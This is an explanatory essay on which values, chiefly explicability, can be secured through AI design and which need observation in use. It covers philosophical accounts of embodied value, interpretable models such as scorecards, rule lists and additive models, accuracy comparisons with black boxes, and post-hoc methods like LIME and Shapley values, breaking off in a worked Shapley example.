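# Which values can be built into an AI system by technical design, and which need its behaviour to be observed

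## What it means to build a value into a system

Since the late 2010s, governments, professional bodies and companies have published hundreds of guidelines on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). In most of them, they ask the people who design and deploy AI systems to respect values such as fairness, privacy and human autonomy. They assume that a designer can make a system serve a value better, for example by picking one kind of model over another, laying out a screen differently or writing a procedure for complaints. Philosophers of technology call this embedding a value. They disagree about when an attempt to do this succeeds, and some of their critics think the phrase itself is a mistake.

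The disagreement matters to anyone who has to judge a system, whether a regulator, a company buying software or a person whose application the software has rejected. They can find some of the evidence they need in the design, before the system goes into service. The rest becomes available only once people use the system, and by then a bad system may already have done harm. It therefore helps to know which values can be judged from the design alone, and to what extent.

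### Four principles

A much-used list of values for AI comes from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that the Commission had set up, presented the guidelines on 8 April 2019, after a first draft had drawn more than 500 comments. The group wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and under "ethical" it set out four principles:

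- Respect for human autonomy: people keep the ability to make and act on their own informed choices when an AI system is involved.
- Prevention of harm: the system does not injure people or make their situation worse.
- Fairness: benefits and burdens fall on people justly, without unjustified bias or discrimination.
- Explicability: people can understand the system's workings, and someone can answer for its decisions.

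The first three closely resemble principles of medical ethics. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), a framework on which the Expert Group drew, adopted four principles from that field (doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice) and added explicability as a fifth. Floridi and Cowls (2019) explained that explicability combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works).

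Explicability combines intelligibility and accountability, and a system can have one without the other. A lender might publish a simple formula for its decisions while nobody there takes responsibility for the results. A hospital might use an image classifier that no one can interpret and still name a doctor who answers for each diagnosis. Under the heading *Explicability*, the Expert Group asks for transparent processes, open communication about a system's capabilities and purpose, and decisions that can be explained, as far as possible, to the people affected, because people cannot properly contest a decision without this information. The group also concedes that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For these "black box" cases it proposes other measures, such as keeping records that let an auditor trace what happened. A system can therefore satisfy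 the principle to different degrees and in different ways.

Buijsman, Klenk and van den Hoven note in *Ethics of AI* that not everyone accepts that explicability belongs on the list of principles. The doubt is understandable because people mostly want an explanation for the sake of something else, such as the chance to object, and the Expert Group itself justifies explicability in this way. But a means can still be worth designing for, and designers can work on explicability fairly directly. Whether it counts as a principle in its own right makes little difference to how far a design can secure it.

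### A loan decision small enough to check by hand

Suppose a lender decides on small loans with this formula:

Score = 2 × monthly income in thousands of euros + 1 × years in present job − 2 × missed payments on record

The lender approves an application if the score is at least 8. One applicant earns 3,000 euros a month, has been in their current job for 2 years and has 1 missed payment on record.

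| Feature | Applicant's value | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (thousands of euros) | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Years in present job | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Missed payments on record | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Score | | | 6 |

The score is 6, two points short, and the lender refuses the loan.

In machine learning, the three recorded facts about the applicant are called features, which are the inputs the model uses. The model is the formula that turns these features into an output, in this case a score. The numbers 2, 1 and −2 are the model's weights. Weights are a type of parameter, a number inside the model that determines how it responds to its inputs. The billions of parameters in a large neural network do the same job as the three in this model.

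Somebody at the lender could have chosen the weights, but in machine learning a program finds them, in a process called training. The program works through records of past borrowers. Each record contains the borrower's features and a label, which is the recorded outcome the model should learn to predict, such as "repaid" or "not repaid". The program adjusts the weights until repaid loans get high scores and unpaid loans get low ones, as far as the data allow. A person still had to decide what to record and what would count as "repaid".

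The threshold of 8 is separate from the model. The score ranks applicants, and the threshold turns the ranking into decisions. A cautious lender could raise the threshold to 10 without changing the model's weights. The interface is everything that people see of the system and can do with it. For the loan officer, it is a screen that shows the score, perhaps with a button to override it. For the applicant, it may be just a letter. One letter might state only that the application was unsuccessful, while another might list the three features and the points each contributed. The model, threshold and decision would be the same in both cases, but only the second letter would show the applicant how the score was reached.

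An inspector can see from the formula how each fact about an applicant affects the score. One missed payment takes away 2 points, as many as 1,000 euros of monthly income adds. A year in the same job adds as much as 500 euros of monthly income. No other facts about the applicant enter the score directly. But the inspector cannot learn from the formula whether a missed payment on the credit file really happened, whether loan officers ever press the override button, or what happens to people who are refused. Those facts belong to the system in a wider sense, which includes the staff, the rules they work under and the suppliers of the data. Engineers and social scientists call such a mixture of equipment, people and rules a sociotechnical system.

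### Intended, embodied and realised values

In 2020 the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a test for when an AI system counts as having a value built in. The test extends an account of ordinary technical objects that he had developed with Peter Kroes, and it depends on distinguishing intended, realised and embodied values. An intended value is one that the designers meant the system to serve. A realised value is one that the system serves in actual operation. An embodied value is one that the system serves when used properly, because its designers made it to do so.

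On this account, an object embodies a value only if it meets two conditions. Its designers must have designed it for that value, and its proper use must be conducive to the value, meaning that it achieves the value or contributes to it under suitable circumstances. The object must also be conducive to the value *because* it was designed for it. "Proper use" means use that follows what van de Poel, following other philosophers of technology, calls the use plan, the designers' account of how to operate the object so that it fulfils its function.

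Three of his examples show how the conditions work. Engineers design a sea dike to protect people against flooding, and it does, so it embodies safety. A bread knife is good for killing as well as for cutting bread, but nobody designed it for killing and no use plan for bread knives includes it, so the knife does not embody that disvalue. A badly designed pacemaker was intended to contribute to the patient's well-being but fails to do so, and therefore does not embody that value.

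The word "because" excludes values that a system realises by accident. If the lender chose three features only because its old computer could not handle more, and applicants then found the formula easy to follow, intelligibility would be a realised value of the system. Van de Poel would not call it embodied until somebody at the lender noticed the benefit and made it one of the purposes of the design. This matters in practice when the lender replaces the computer, since nobody will think to protect a benefit they did not know the old system had.

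Testing only whether the designers took the four principles seriously would be simpler but inadequate, because good intentions can still end in complete failure, as the pacemaker example shows. Such a test would pass every well-meant product on the market.

The opposite proposal is to judge a system by its outcomes alone. Van de Poel objects that outcomes are known only once the system is in operation, whereas we would like to judge it earlier, and that some outcomes reveal little about the system. A fatal accident involving a self-driving car does not necessarily mean the car was unsafe, because freak circumstances or unintended use may have caused the accident.

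Both complaints rest on a point from the philosophy of value. On the view van de Poel adopts, to call a thing valuable is to hold that there are reasons to favour it by admiring, protecting or using it, and those reasons have to come from the thing itself. Someone who has promised an object to another person has a reason to guard it against thieves, but it would be odd to conclude that the promise has made the object more valuable. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reasons problem. A test by intentions relies on reasons that come from the designers, and a test by outcomes may rely on reasons that come from misuse or bad luck. The concept of embodied value is supposed to cover only the value that belongs to the system itself.

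The three-way distinction is useful when something goes wrong because it sorts failures by the repair they need. If the lender's letter explains every refusal clearly but the branch staff never post it, the design is fine and the staff need to change what they do. If the letter goes out but is unreadable, someone has to rewrite it, however diligent the staff are. A third kind of failure occurs when the system works as planned but the plan left out something that matters. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of Uber, whose software raised fares automatically whenever demand rose. During a hostage crisis in Sydney in 2014, it raised them for people trying to get away. Uber had not thought of emergencies as a separate case, and it eventually set up a control room where an operator could switch the algorithm off.

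Critics sometimes overlook that van de Poel applies his test to whole sociotechnical systems as well as to devices, as the Uber repair illustrates. A system passes if it is conducive to the value because of the components that somebody designed for that value, even if other components do not serve it. Rules count as components, since people design rules too. The lender could therefore build accountability into its loan system without changing any of the model's weights, by requiring a named officer to sign each refusal and give reasons. Buijsman and colleagues report that an insurer in New Zealand did something similar. Its software pays out every claim it approves, which settles almost 95% of applications nearly at once, and passes every potential rejection to a person for full review. Each rejection therefore comes with a clear reason and a person who answers for it. This suited the insurer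 because fraud was rare and it could afford to pay some claims wrongly, but it would be a poor fit for many other organisations.

People may ignore a rule for years, whereas a program applies its weights every time it runs. But software that keeps learning while in use can drift away from a value it once embodied.

### Harm that nobody intended

Van de Poel himself raises the hardest case for this account. A company builds a recommender system, which chooses the videos or articles to show people, and sincerely designs it to serve its customers. In use, the system systematically steers people into narrow circles of like-minded material, some of it false, though no one intended this. The designers never aimed at untruth or disrespect, so the design condition is not met. The account therefore implies that the system does not embody those disvalues, which will sound like an excuse to most people.

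He answers that once a harm occurs systematically, designers can no longer plead that they did not intend it, and they are obliged to redesign the system to avoid it. If they do nothing, one can fault the system for failing to embody positive values, such as truthfulness, that they should by then have designed for, rather than for having a bad value built in.

This is a sensible account of responsibility, but it works less well as a test of systems, because the obligation begins only when somebody has noticed the pattern. A lender may favour applicants who have spent longer in their present job, simply because this predicts repayment, and so keep turning away people who recently moved for work. Until someone counts the refusals, there is nothing in the lender's intentions to criticise, and the formula looks harmless.

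### Judging a thing by what it enables

Michael Klenk, another philosopher of technology, who co-wrote *Ethics of AI*, draws the conclusion van de Poel resists and drops designers' intentions from the test. He has two kinds of objection to keeping them.

One difficulty is that nobody can see a designer's intention, and it is hard to infer from the finished object because many different intentions lead to the same choice. A designer may pick wood to save money, to buy locally or because it is pleasant to touch. Documents such as design briefs help, as Klenk grants, but they do not remove the difficulty. Suppose a manufacturer copies a product exactly, for reasons very different from the original designer's, and documents those reasons too. The two objects are physically identical but have different histories, so on van de Poel's account they may embody different values. If a second lender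 copied the first lender's clear refusal letter merely to save on drafting costs, an auditor comparing the letters would find it strange to pass one and fail the other.

Klenk's other objection is that if the original designer's intentions determine an object's value, that value is fixed when the object is made. It cannot change when people put the object to new uses, which they do all the time. He mentions portable cassette players, which some listeners used to play religious sermons.

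Klenk replaces intentions with affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers to a creature. A knee-high, flat, rigid surface affords sitting to an adult, though not to a small child, whether or not anyone sits down. Klenk holds that an artefact embodies a value if and only if it affords some ability to a set of people under certain conditions, and there is reason to respond positively to that ability (for a positive value) or negatively (for a negative one). An assault rifle makes killing easy for almost anyone who tries. There is strong reason to oppose that, so the rifle embodies a negative value, whatever its inventor intended. By this definition, the recommender system also embodies a negative value, a conclusion that van de Poel's test does not support, provided that the system does make ordinary users more likely to end up misinformed.

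If intentions don't count, the bread knife seems to embody killing after all, and so does nearly every solid object in the kitchen. Van de Poel rejects Klenk's account because it would mean that things embody far too many values. Klenk recognises the problem and discusses a comic film about a murderer who uses a spoon and takes years to kill his victim. He responds by grading affordances by how many people gain the ability, how likely they are to succeed if they try, and how normal the circumstances are in which they would. A spoon then scores close to zero for killing and a rifle scores high. He admits that he has no neutral definition of "normal", and expects people to rely on a shared practical sense of it.

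Van de Poel can make a thing's values depend less on the moment of its creation, because he counts redesign as design. He also counts users as redesigners when they work out a new way of using a thing and pass it on, since they have then given it a new use plan. The sermon listeners arguably did this. Counting redesign as design answers the objection about change rather well, but it strengthens the objection about knowledge, because someone would have to find out the intentions of more people.

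Klenk seems to be right that a designer's intentions matter little to anyone checking an AI system. If the refusal letter lets applicants understand the decision, it makes little difference why the lender wrote it that way. Intentions do matter for other purposes, chiefly deciding whom to hold responsible and guessing whether a good feature will survive the next update. Klenk himself regards the two accounts as compatible. They also share a weakness, because "proper use" in one and "normal circumstances" in the other both refer to how people will behave, which a designer can only make an assumption about.

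### Whether a value is the kind of thing one can insert

A more radical criticism comes from science and technology studies, where researchers use the term "co-production" to describe how new technologies and people's values change each other. Writers who apply this idea to AI argue that it is confused to speak of embedding values in a system. If "AI" means the code, they argue, it cannot contain a value, because code is a string of symbols and a value is something that people consider important. If "AI" means the wider sociotechnical system, it includes values only because it includes people, who attribute values to the technology based on its effects.

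Their best evidence is a 2019 study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of an advertisement for jobs in science and technology. The advertisement was deliberately gender-neutral, but on a social network it reached fewer women than men. The network's program auctioned each viewer's attention, and because sellers of consumer products compete to reach young women, showing them any advertisement costs more. Someone searching the program for a rule about gender would have found none, because the skew came from the code combined with other advertisers' bidding habits.

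The critics' second argument is that values are poorly suited to being built into a device because what they demand changes over time. They point out that respect for persons became connected with informed consent in medical experiments only in the 1970s.

Some of the dispute is about the meaning of "value". The critics take a value to be whatever a person or group regards as important. With that definition, it is almost trivial that people have values and programs do not. Van de Poel takes a value to be what there is good reason to favour, whether or not anyone does. He chose this definition because people sometimes prize worthless things and overlook good ones. An object's properties can supply such reasons. For example, a dike's height is a reason to feel safe behind it, even for someone who has never thought about it.

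The advertising study's objection, by contrast, does not depend on any definition. The study shows that an outcome people care about can arise from code even when no one could have found it by inspecting the code. A defender of embedding can fairly answer that the code still contributed, since the network had chosen to allocate attention by price and another rule would presumably have produced another distribution. Van de Poel would add that he never confined the test to code. The critics also accept that redesign can fix some of the problems, provided it goes beyond re-coding. The two sides therefore disagree less than their terms suggest, and the remaining criticism is a warning against certifying a system on the basis of its code alone.

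Computer science researchers have also been moving towards the view that building values into a system continues over time. They usually call the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values "value alignment". Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, object to treating a value such as privacy as a fixed set of preferences for a program to optimise. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, analysed 172 articles and defined alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous systems. Their sample stops in November 2023 and a single researcher coded it, so the definition is one informed reading of the literature, not a settled consensus. Van de Poel could easily accept it, since he also thinks design continues after a system enters service. A particular version of a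 system can embody a value at a particular time, on a particular understanding of that value. An inspector can still check this claim, though it is narrower than the word "embed" suggests.

### From a value to something one can check

Buijsman and colleagues describe a common method the inspector could use. It starts with a value, derives norms from it, and then turns those norms into design requirements concrete enough for someone to implement and verify. For the loan system, the value might be explicability. One norm could be that people the lender refuses can learn why. A requirement might then be that every refusal letter lists the three features, the applicant's figure for each, and the points each contributed.

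Someone with the letter template and the program that fills it in can verify the requirement in an afternoon. If the program always prints the table, the result holds for every future applicant. But the requirement is a proxy for the norm, and the norm is a proxy for the value, and either may be a poor one. Applicants may not understand what a "point" is. Or they may understand the table but not know whom to contact about a missed payment recorded in error, in which case the lender has provided for intelligibility but not accountability. Tzeng and Dignum distinguish verification, which establishes that the implementation correctly incorporates the values, from validation, which establishes that the resulting decisions accord with them.

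Mechanisms meant to serve a value differ in how much we can establish by inspecting the design and how much only by watching people use the system. Anyone can count the features in a formula, but an "appeal" button may be on the screen for years without one appeal succeeding. We therefore need to consider each mechanism separately.

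## Choosing how complex the model is

A loan officer could work through the lender's three-feature formula by hand. The lender could instead have bought a model with hundreds of features and thousands of parameters, which nobody at the branch could follow. Developers choose how complex a model is before the system goes into service, and an inspector can see that choice in the finished model. This should therefore be the design choice most likely to make a system explicable, if any can.

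### Putting a price on size

Model complexity is how much a person would have to follow to trace an output, and how it is measured depends on the kind of model. For a weighted sum like the lender's, people count the features whose weight is not zero. For a list of if-then rules, they count the rules. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and people usually count its leaves, the end points where it gives a prediction. Interactions between features also make an output harder to trace. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, for example if a missed payment lowers a high earner's score less than a low earner's.

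These counts have no common scale, so nobody can say whether a tree with eight leaves is simpler than a formula with eight features. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) therefore does not rank different kinds of model by interpretability. Even within one kind of model, there is more than one thing to measure. *Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (Shankar and Cohen, 2026) combines sparsity, smoothness and statistical uncertainty in a single penalty, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each.

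Once developers have picked a measure, they can make it part of training. The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes the standard method. The program searches for the model that makes this sum as small as possible:

Average prediction error + C × model size

The average prediction error is the share of past cases that the model gets wrong. C, which most papers write as λ, is a number that the developers fix in advance. The program adds another feature or rule only if that cuts the error by at least C, so at C = 0.01 each addition must cut the error by at least one percentage point.

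Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 past loans and the three-feature formula misclassifies 150 of them. Adding a fourth feature, such as the number of bank accounts, would reduce the errors to 144. At C = 0.01, the total is 0.150 + 0.03 = 0.180 with three features and 0.144 + 0.04 = 0.184 with four, so the program keeps three. At C = 0.005, the totals are 0.165 and 0.164, so the program adds the fourth feature.

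The program cannot find the right C by the same calculation, because the sum is always smallest when C is zero. Developers often try several values and keep the one whose model predicts best on records they held back from training. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its data, but it sets C for accuracy. If the lender wants a formula that applicants can follow, somebody has to decide how many extra mistakes to accept for it. A C higher than accuracy alone would justify is fairly good evidence that the designers were aiming at simplicity, so Klenk's complaint that nobody can see a designer's intention has less force here.

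A high penalty per rule, C, can also count against small groups. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) proves that every rule in the best possible rule list must decide at least a fraction C of the training cases. This is because deleting a rule lowers the total penalty by C and raises the error rate by at most the fraction of cases the rule decided. With 1,000 loans and C = 0.01, each rule has to decide at least ten loans. If only eight past borrowers were seasonal workers, who repaid reliably despite short spells in each job, the best list could not include a rule just for them, however accurate.

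### Three forms that a person can read

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. The lender's formula is a scorecard, the oldest type, which adds up whole-number points. Criminologists have drawn up scorecards by hand since at least 1928, and doctors have produced hundreds. Rudin warns that training an ordinary weighted sum and then rounding off the weights tends to give inaccurate models. RiskSLIM, a program she recommends, instead searches directly among whole-number weights from −10 to 10 and adds a penalty C for each nonzero weight.

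One of its products predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. Four of its five items add a point each, including being 18 to 24 at release and having at least two prior arrests, and the fifth subtracts a point for being 40 or over. A total of 0 corresponds to a 26.9% risk, a total of 1 to 50%, and a total of 4 to 95.3%.

Anyone with the facts can recompute such a score and see what each fact contributed. They can also combine the score with information the model did not have. If the loan officer learns that the missed payment was the bank's mistake, they can add back the 2 points and see that the applicant reaches 8. Rudin contrasts this with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so a judge has to allow for that separately, without knowing how the score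 was calculated. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know about the omission.

A rule list gives reasons in another way. Angelino and colleagues wrote a program called CORELS that produced this list from court records in Broward County, Florida, where "yes" means a new criminal charge within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
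3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

The first rule that fits decides the case, so every prediction has one identifiable reason. A reader can see within a minute, without statistics, that race does not appear in the list and that the list predicts a new offence for any 19-year-old man, whatever his record. They may well object to that prediction.

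Finding the best list is hard because there are many candidates. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and keeps track of the best complete list so far. Later rules cannot undo the mistakes of earlier ones, so once the mistakes of the first few rules plus the penalty for those rules exceed the best list's total, the program can discard every list that begins that way. When no lists remain to examine, it has proved that no list built from the same candidate rules has a lower total on the training data. Without such a proof, developers whose simple model does badly cannot tell whether the cause is its simplicity or a search that missed a better model.

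Scorecards and rule lists are both rather rigid. The lender's formula gives 2 points for every extra 1,000 euros of monthly income, although the step from 1,000 to 2,000 euros probably matters more for repayment than the step from 9,000 to 10,000. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

Score = f₁(income) + f₂(years in present job) + f₃(missed payments)

The income curve might climb to 6 points at 3,000 euros and then flatten out. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) explains that a program builds each curve from simple standard pieces, with a penalty for roughness. The complexity penalty here therefore grows with how wiggly the curves are as well as with the number of features.

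An inspector can study the curves one at a time because the points for income, for example, do not depend on anything else about the applicant. They would look for dips in each curve. If the curve for years in the job fell between ten and twelve years, the lender would be penalising people for staying in their jobs, probably because of a few unusual records. Developers can prevent such dips by requiring a curve to run in one direction only. Inspectors should also check how many past cases support each part of a curve, since Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, found sharp bends where their models had no data.

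An additive model's curves can be read separately because the model cannot represent interactions between features. Developers can add a term for each pair of features, which a reader inspects as a coloured map instead of a curve. Three features have three pairs, but 23 features have 253, and few people would look at that many maps.

### Does a simple model predict worse?

Rudin argues that a model need not lose accuracy to be explainable, and calls the contrary assumption, which many developers hold, a myth. She reproduces a chart from a 2016 funding call by DARPA, the American defence research agency, which shows accuracy falling steadily as explainability rises but has no units on its axes and no data behind it. Her claim is limited to data with meaningful features, such as age, income or number of arrests. With such data, she says, simple methods usually do about as well as complicated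 ones once the data is properly prepared. She adds that she had yet to find a high-stakes decision that needed a black box, by which she means a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret.

She adds that comparisons on a fixed dataset miss part of the benefit. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The larger gains came when the team could read a model's results, notice problems in the data and fix them. She also distrusts post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training, because they can misdescribe what a black box calculates.

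Complexity also leaves more room for clerical error. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of the surveys will contain a mistake. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 73% with 130 entries and 3% with the lender's three features.

Rudin's best-known evidence is the recidivism comparison. Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on 6,907 people from Broward County, repeatedly training on nine tenths of the records and testing on the rest. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference well within the variation between test rounds. It is striking that three rules matched a tool with 130 questions, but two facts make this weaker evidence about complexity. First, neither method predicts very well, since 46% of the people faced a new charge and always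 predicting "no" would have been right 54% of the time. Second, by Rudin's own account, COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that keeping COMPAS secret did not make it more accurate than the rule lists, and that a simple model does little for explicability if nobody may see it.

The credit comparison used stronger competing models. In 2018 FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released data on loan applicants with 23 features and invited researchers to build a black box and explain it. Rudin and five colleagues instead submitted an additive model, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). It sorts the features into ten groups, such as length of credit history. The model uses step-shaped curves to estimate the risk of default from each group, then combines the ten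 estimates in a weighted sum. The results below come from *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021). AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. XGBoost is a widely used program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model in ten groups | 73.8% | 0.806 |
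| XGBoost, prepared features | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network, prepared features | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| XGBoost, original features | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum), original features | 69.9% | 0.771 |

The top three methods perform almost equally well. Preparing the data made more difference than the choice of algorithm. Every method did better when the team divided each feature into intervals than when it used the original numbers. *An Interpretable Model* attributes the tie to the fact that each of the 23 features already means something to a person. Somebody had done much of the work before training began. One feature is itself an outside risk estimate that combines other risk markers, so a count of features can understate how much calculation goes into a decision.

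Newer comparisons cover far more datasets and mostly find small gaps. Dimitriadis and colleagues ran an additive model with pairwise terms on 300 datasets. It came 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at sorting cases into classes. They also cut whole regions out of the training data to test the model under distribution shift, where the cases in use differ from those in training. Its performance dropped less than that of LightGBM, a relative of XGBoost, on 18 of 22 datasets, though two datasets account for more than half of the average advantage. However, their model includes every possible pair of features, and a version with only a single curve for each feature, the kind an inspector can really read, did worse.

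In other results from the past year, interpretable models score between zero and a few points lower than black boxes. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 82.87% on 55 datasets, against 83.33% for the best black box of the same family. A person can inspect how much each past case counted towards that model's prediction, but a neural network still determines which cases are similar. An interpretable network called *XNNTab* (2025) matched black boxes on some datasets and fell slightly behind XGBoost on another. The clearest loss is in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), where a black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model reached 0.900. In a thousand pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black box would put about 17 more in the right order.

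A lender cannot know in advance which result it will get. Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found a fairly stable ranking for predicting quantities but none for classification, which is the lender's task. The characteristics of a dataset did not reliably indicate which method would do best. They also found that methods which search hard for small models take much longer to train. These findings support the weaker of two rules that Rudin proposes for high-stakes decisions, which would require anyone introducing a black box to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. Her stronger rule would forbid a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker rule would at least make lenders measure the difference in accuracy instead of assuming it, though this would take some computing time and expertise.

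### Why a good simple model often exists

Rudin's explanation for the near-ties starts with the limits of data. With 1,000 past loans, chance alone can shift a measured error rate of 15% by about two percentage points either way, so the lender has no good reason to prefer a model with 15% errors to one with 16%. Changing a weight from 2 to 2.1 would hardly alter the results, and swapping one feature for a related one might not alter them much either. All the models that do about equally well on the same task and data form the Rashomon set, named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

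Rudin conjectures that a large and varied set of equally good models probably includes some that a simpler function can closely approximate, in which case the simpler function belongs to the set too. In support, she notes that methods as different as random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote) and neural networks often perform alike on the same data. She welcomes having several equally good models, because experts can choose the most readable one. But the choice can matter to an applicant, because equally good models may disagree about the same person. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) treats such disagreement as a ground for challenging the decision.

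Even an enormous set of accurate models may contain none that a person could read, so the step from "many" to "simple" is weak. An image classifier receives hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and the brightness of any one pixel is almost no evidence of whether the picture shows a sparrow. Every accurate model has to combine a great many pixels, so no simple scorecard of pixels would work. Language is much the same, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision and that counting pixels makes no sense as a measure of simplicity.

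She responds by changing what counts as interpretable. She and her colleagues built a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical head or throat, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the networks they started from. It is easier to understand because a person can see which comparisons decided the classification, but nobody can follow by hand how the network computes the similarity between two heads.

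Very large feature sets cause trouble even in tabular data when the information is spread thinly. Suppose 500 features each cut the error by 0.02 percentage points. Together they would cut it by 10 points, but at C = 0.001 each one reduces the error by less than the penalty for including it, so the program leaves them all out. *Transparent AI* (2025) also predicts wider accuracy gaps where data have many dimensions or the patterns are subtle. This should matter little to a lender with three good features, but one that wants to use every transaction in an applicant's bank account might have to choose between accuracy and a formula short enough to fit in a letter.

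### Whether people understand a simple model

Researchers call the models above interpretable because of their form. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether this form helps the people who use the models. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online in the United States, and published their hypotheses beforehand.

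Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York City with the help of a model that used either two features or eight. Within each group, some could see the model's weights and others saw only the inputs and the prediction. The two-feature model was as simple as the lender's. It added 350,000 dollars per bathroom to 1,000 dollars per square foot, then subtracted 260,000 dollars. The researchers chose ordinary flats for which both models gave the same rounded prediction, so only the presentation varied. In the first experiment, 998 people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Another 252 estimated the prices without a model, for comparison.

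People who could see the two-feature formula were better at guessing the model's output (p < 0.001, so chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand trials). But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, even though following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last flat was chosen to make the formula fail. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula valued it at 1,516,000 dollars because it adds 350,000 dollars per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who were shown the weights corrected this prediction less than people who saw no weights (p = 0.003), even though they could see the amount added per bathroom. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

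In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. The researchers suspected that the displayed numbers had distracted people from how unusual the flat was. To test this, they ran a fourth experiment in which they warned half of the 800 participants that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again did worse. With the warning, everyone corrected the model more, and the researchers found no significant difference between those who saw the weights and those who did not.

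The participants were lay people earning a dollar or two for a task with nothing at stake, and they used one kind of model in one domain. Loan officers who work with the same scorecard every day might do better, or might stop looking at it. Transparency was still useful to the researchers, who designed the trap by reading the formula and noticing that it overvalued bathrooms. They say this would have been harder with a black box. The researchers were looking for a fault and had time to search, while the same three numbers hindered participants who were trying to price a flat.

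An auditor can confirm from the lender's files that the model has three features, and can use the formula to look for absurd results before anyone applies for a loan. To find out whether loan officers understand the model, the lender has to test them. It could give them twenty applications, a few with a planted error such as an income entered twice, and ask them to predict each score and mark any they would not trust. The lender should repeat the test whenever it changes the screen, because in the New York experiment, the order of the steps and a one-line warning both affected what people noticed, even though the formula stayed the same.

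## Explaining models too complex to read

Suppose the lender buys a neural network that reads every transaction in an applicant's bank account and predicts repayment clearly better than the three-feature formula. Nobody can follow its calculation, so the refusal letter can no longer list the points each feature contributed. The lender could add a separate program that explains the network's outputs, or it could ask for a network whose internal steps people can at least partly read. *Explainable AI* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the added program "explainable AI" and the readable design "interpretable AI", but notes that people sometimes use the terms interchangeably.

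### Explaining a finished model from outside

Many post-hoc methods need nothing more than the ability to run the model on inputs of their choice. LIME, a method from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains one decision at a time. For the refused applicant, it would work like this:

1. Make up several thousand applicants by varying the recorded figures.
2. Run the complex model on each of them.
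3. Give more weight to the made-up applicants who resemble the real one.
4. Fit a short weighted sum that reproduces the model's outputs as closely as possible, above all for the applicants with the most weight.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. The last step resembles training a scorecard and also favours using few features, but the program fits the weights to the model's outputs instead of to past repayments. A good LIME explanation therefore reproduces the model's mistakes too.

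LIME's best fit may still be a poor one. According to the 2016 paper, if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. A user can at least measure the fit and report it. Somebody also has to choose what counts as "close". *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) points out that LIME as implemented samples from the whole range of the data, whichever case is being explained, and relies on weighting to make the result local. An applicant with unusual figures may therefore have very few made-up neighbours. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the weights can also jump from one input to the next, so two nearly identical applicants might receive different reasons.

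Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values to game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. In machine learning, the players are the features and the payoff is the score. The calculation starts with a comparison applicant's figures and replaces them one at a time with the real applicant's. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when its figure is replaced, across every possible order of replacement.

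For example, a complex model might use only income and missed payments and still approve applicants at 8 points. The comparison applicant has an average income and no missed payments.

| Income | Missed payments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 5 |
| Applicant's | 0 | 7 |
| Average | 1 | 2 |
| Applicant's | 1 | 6 |

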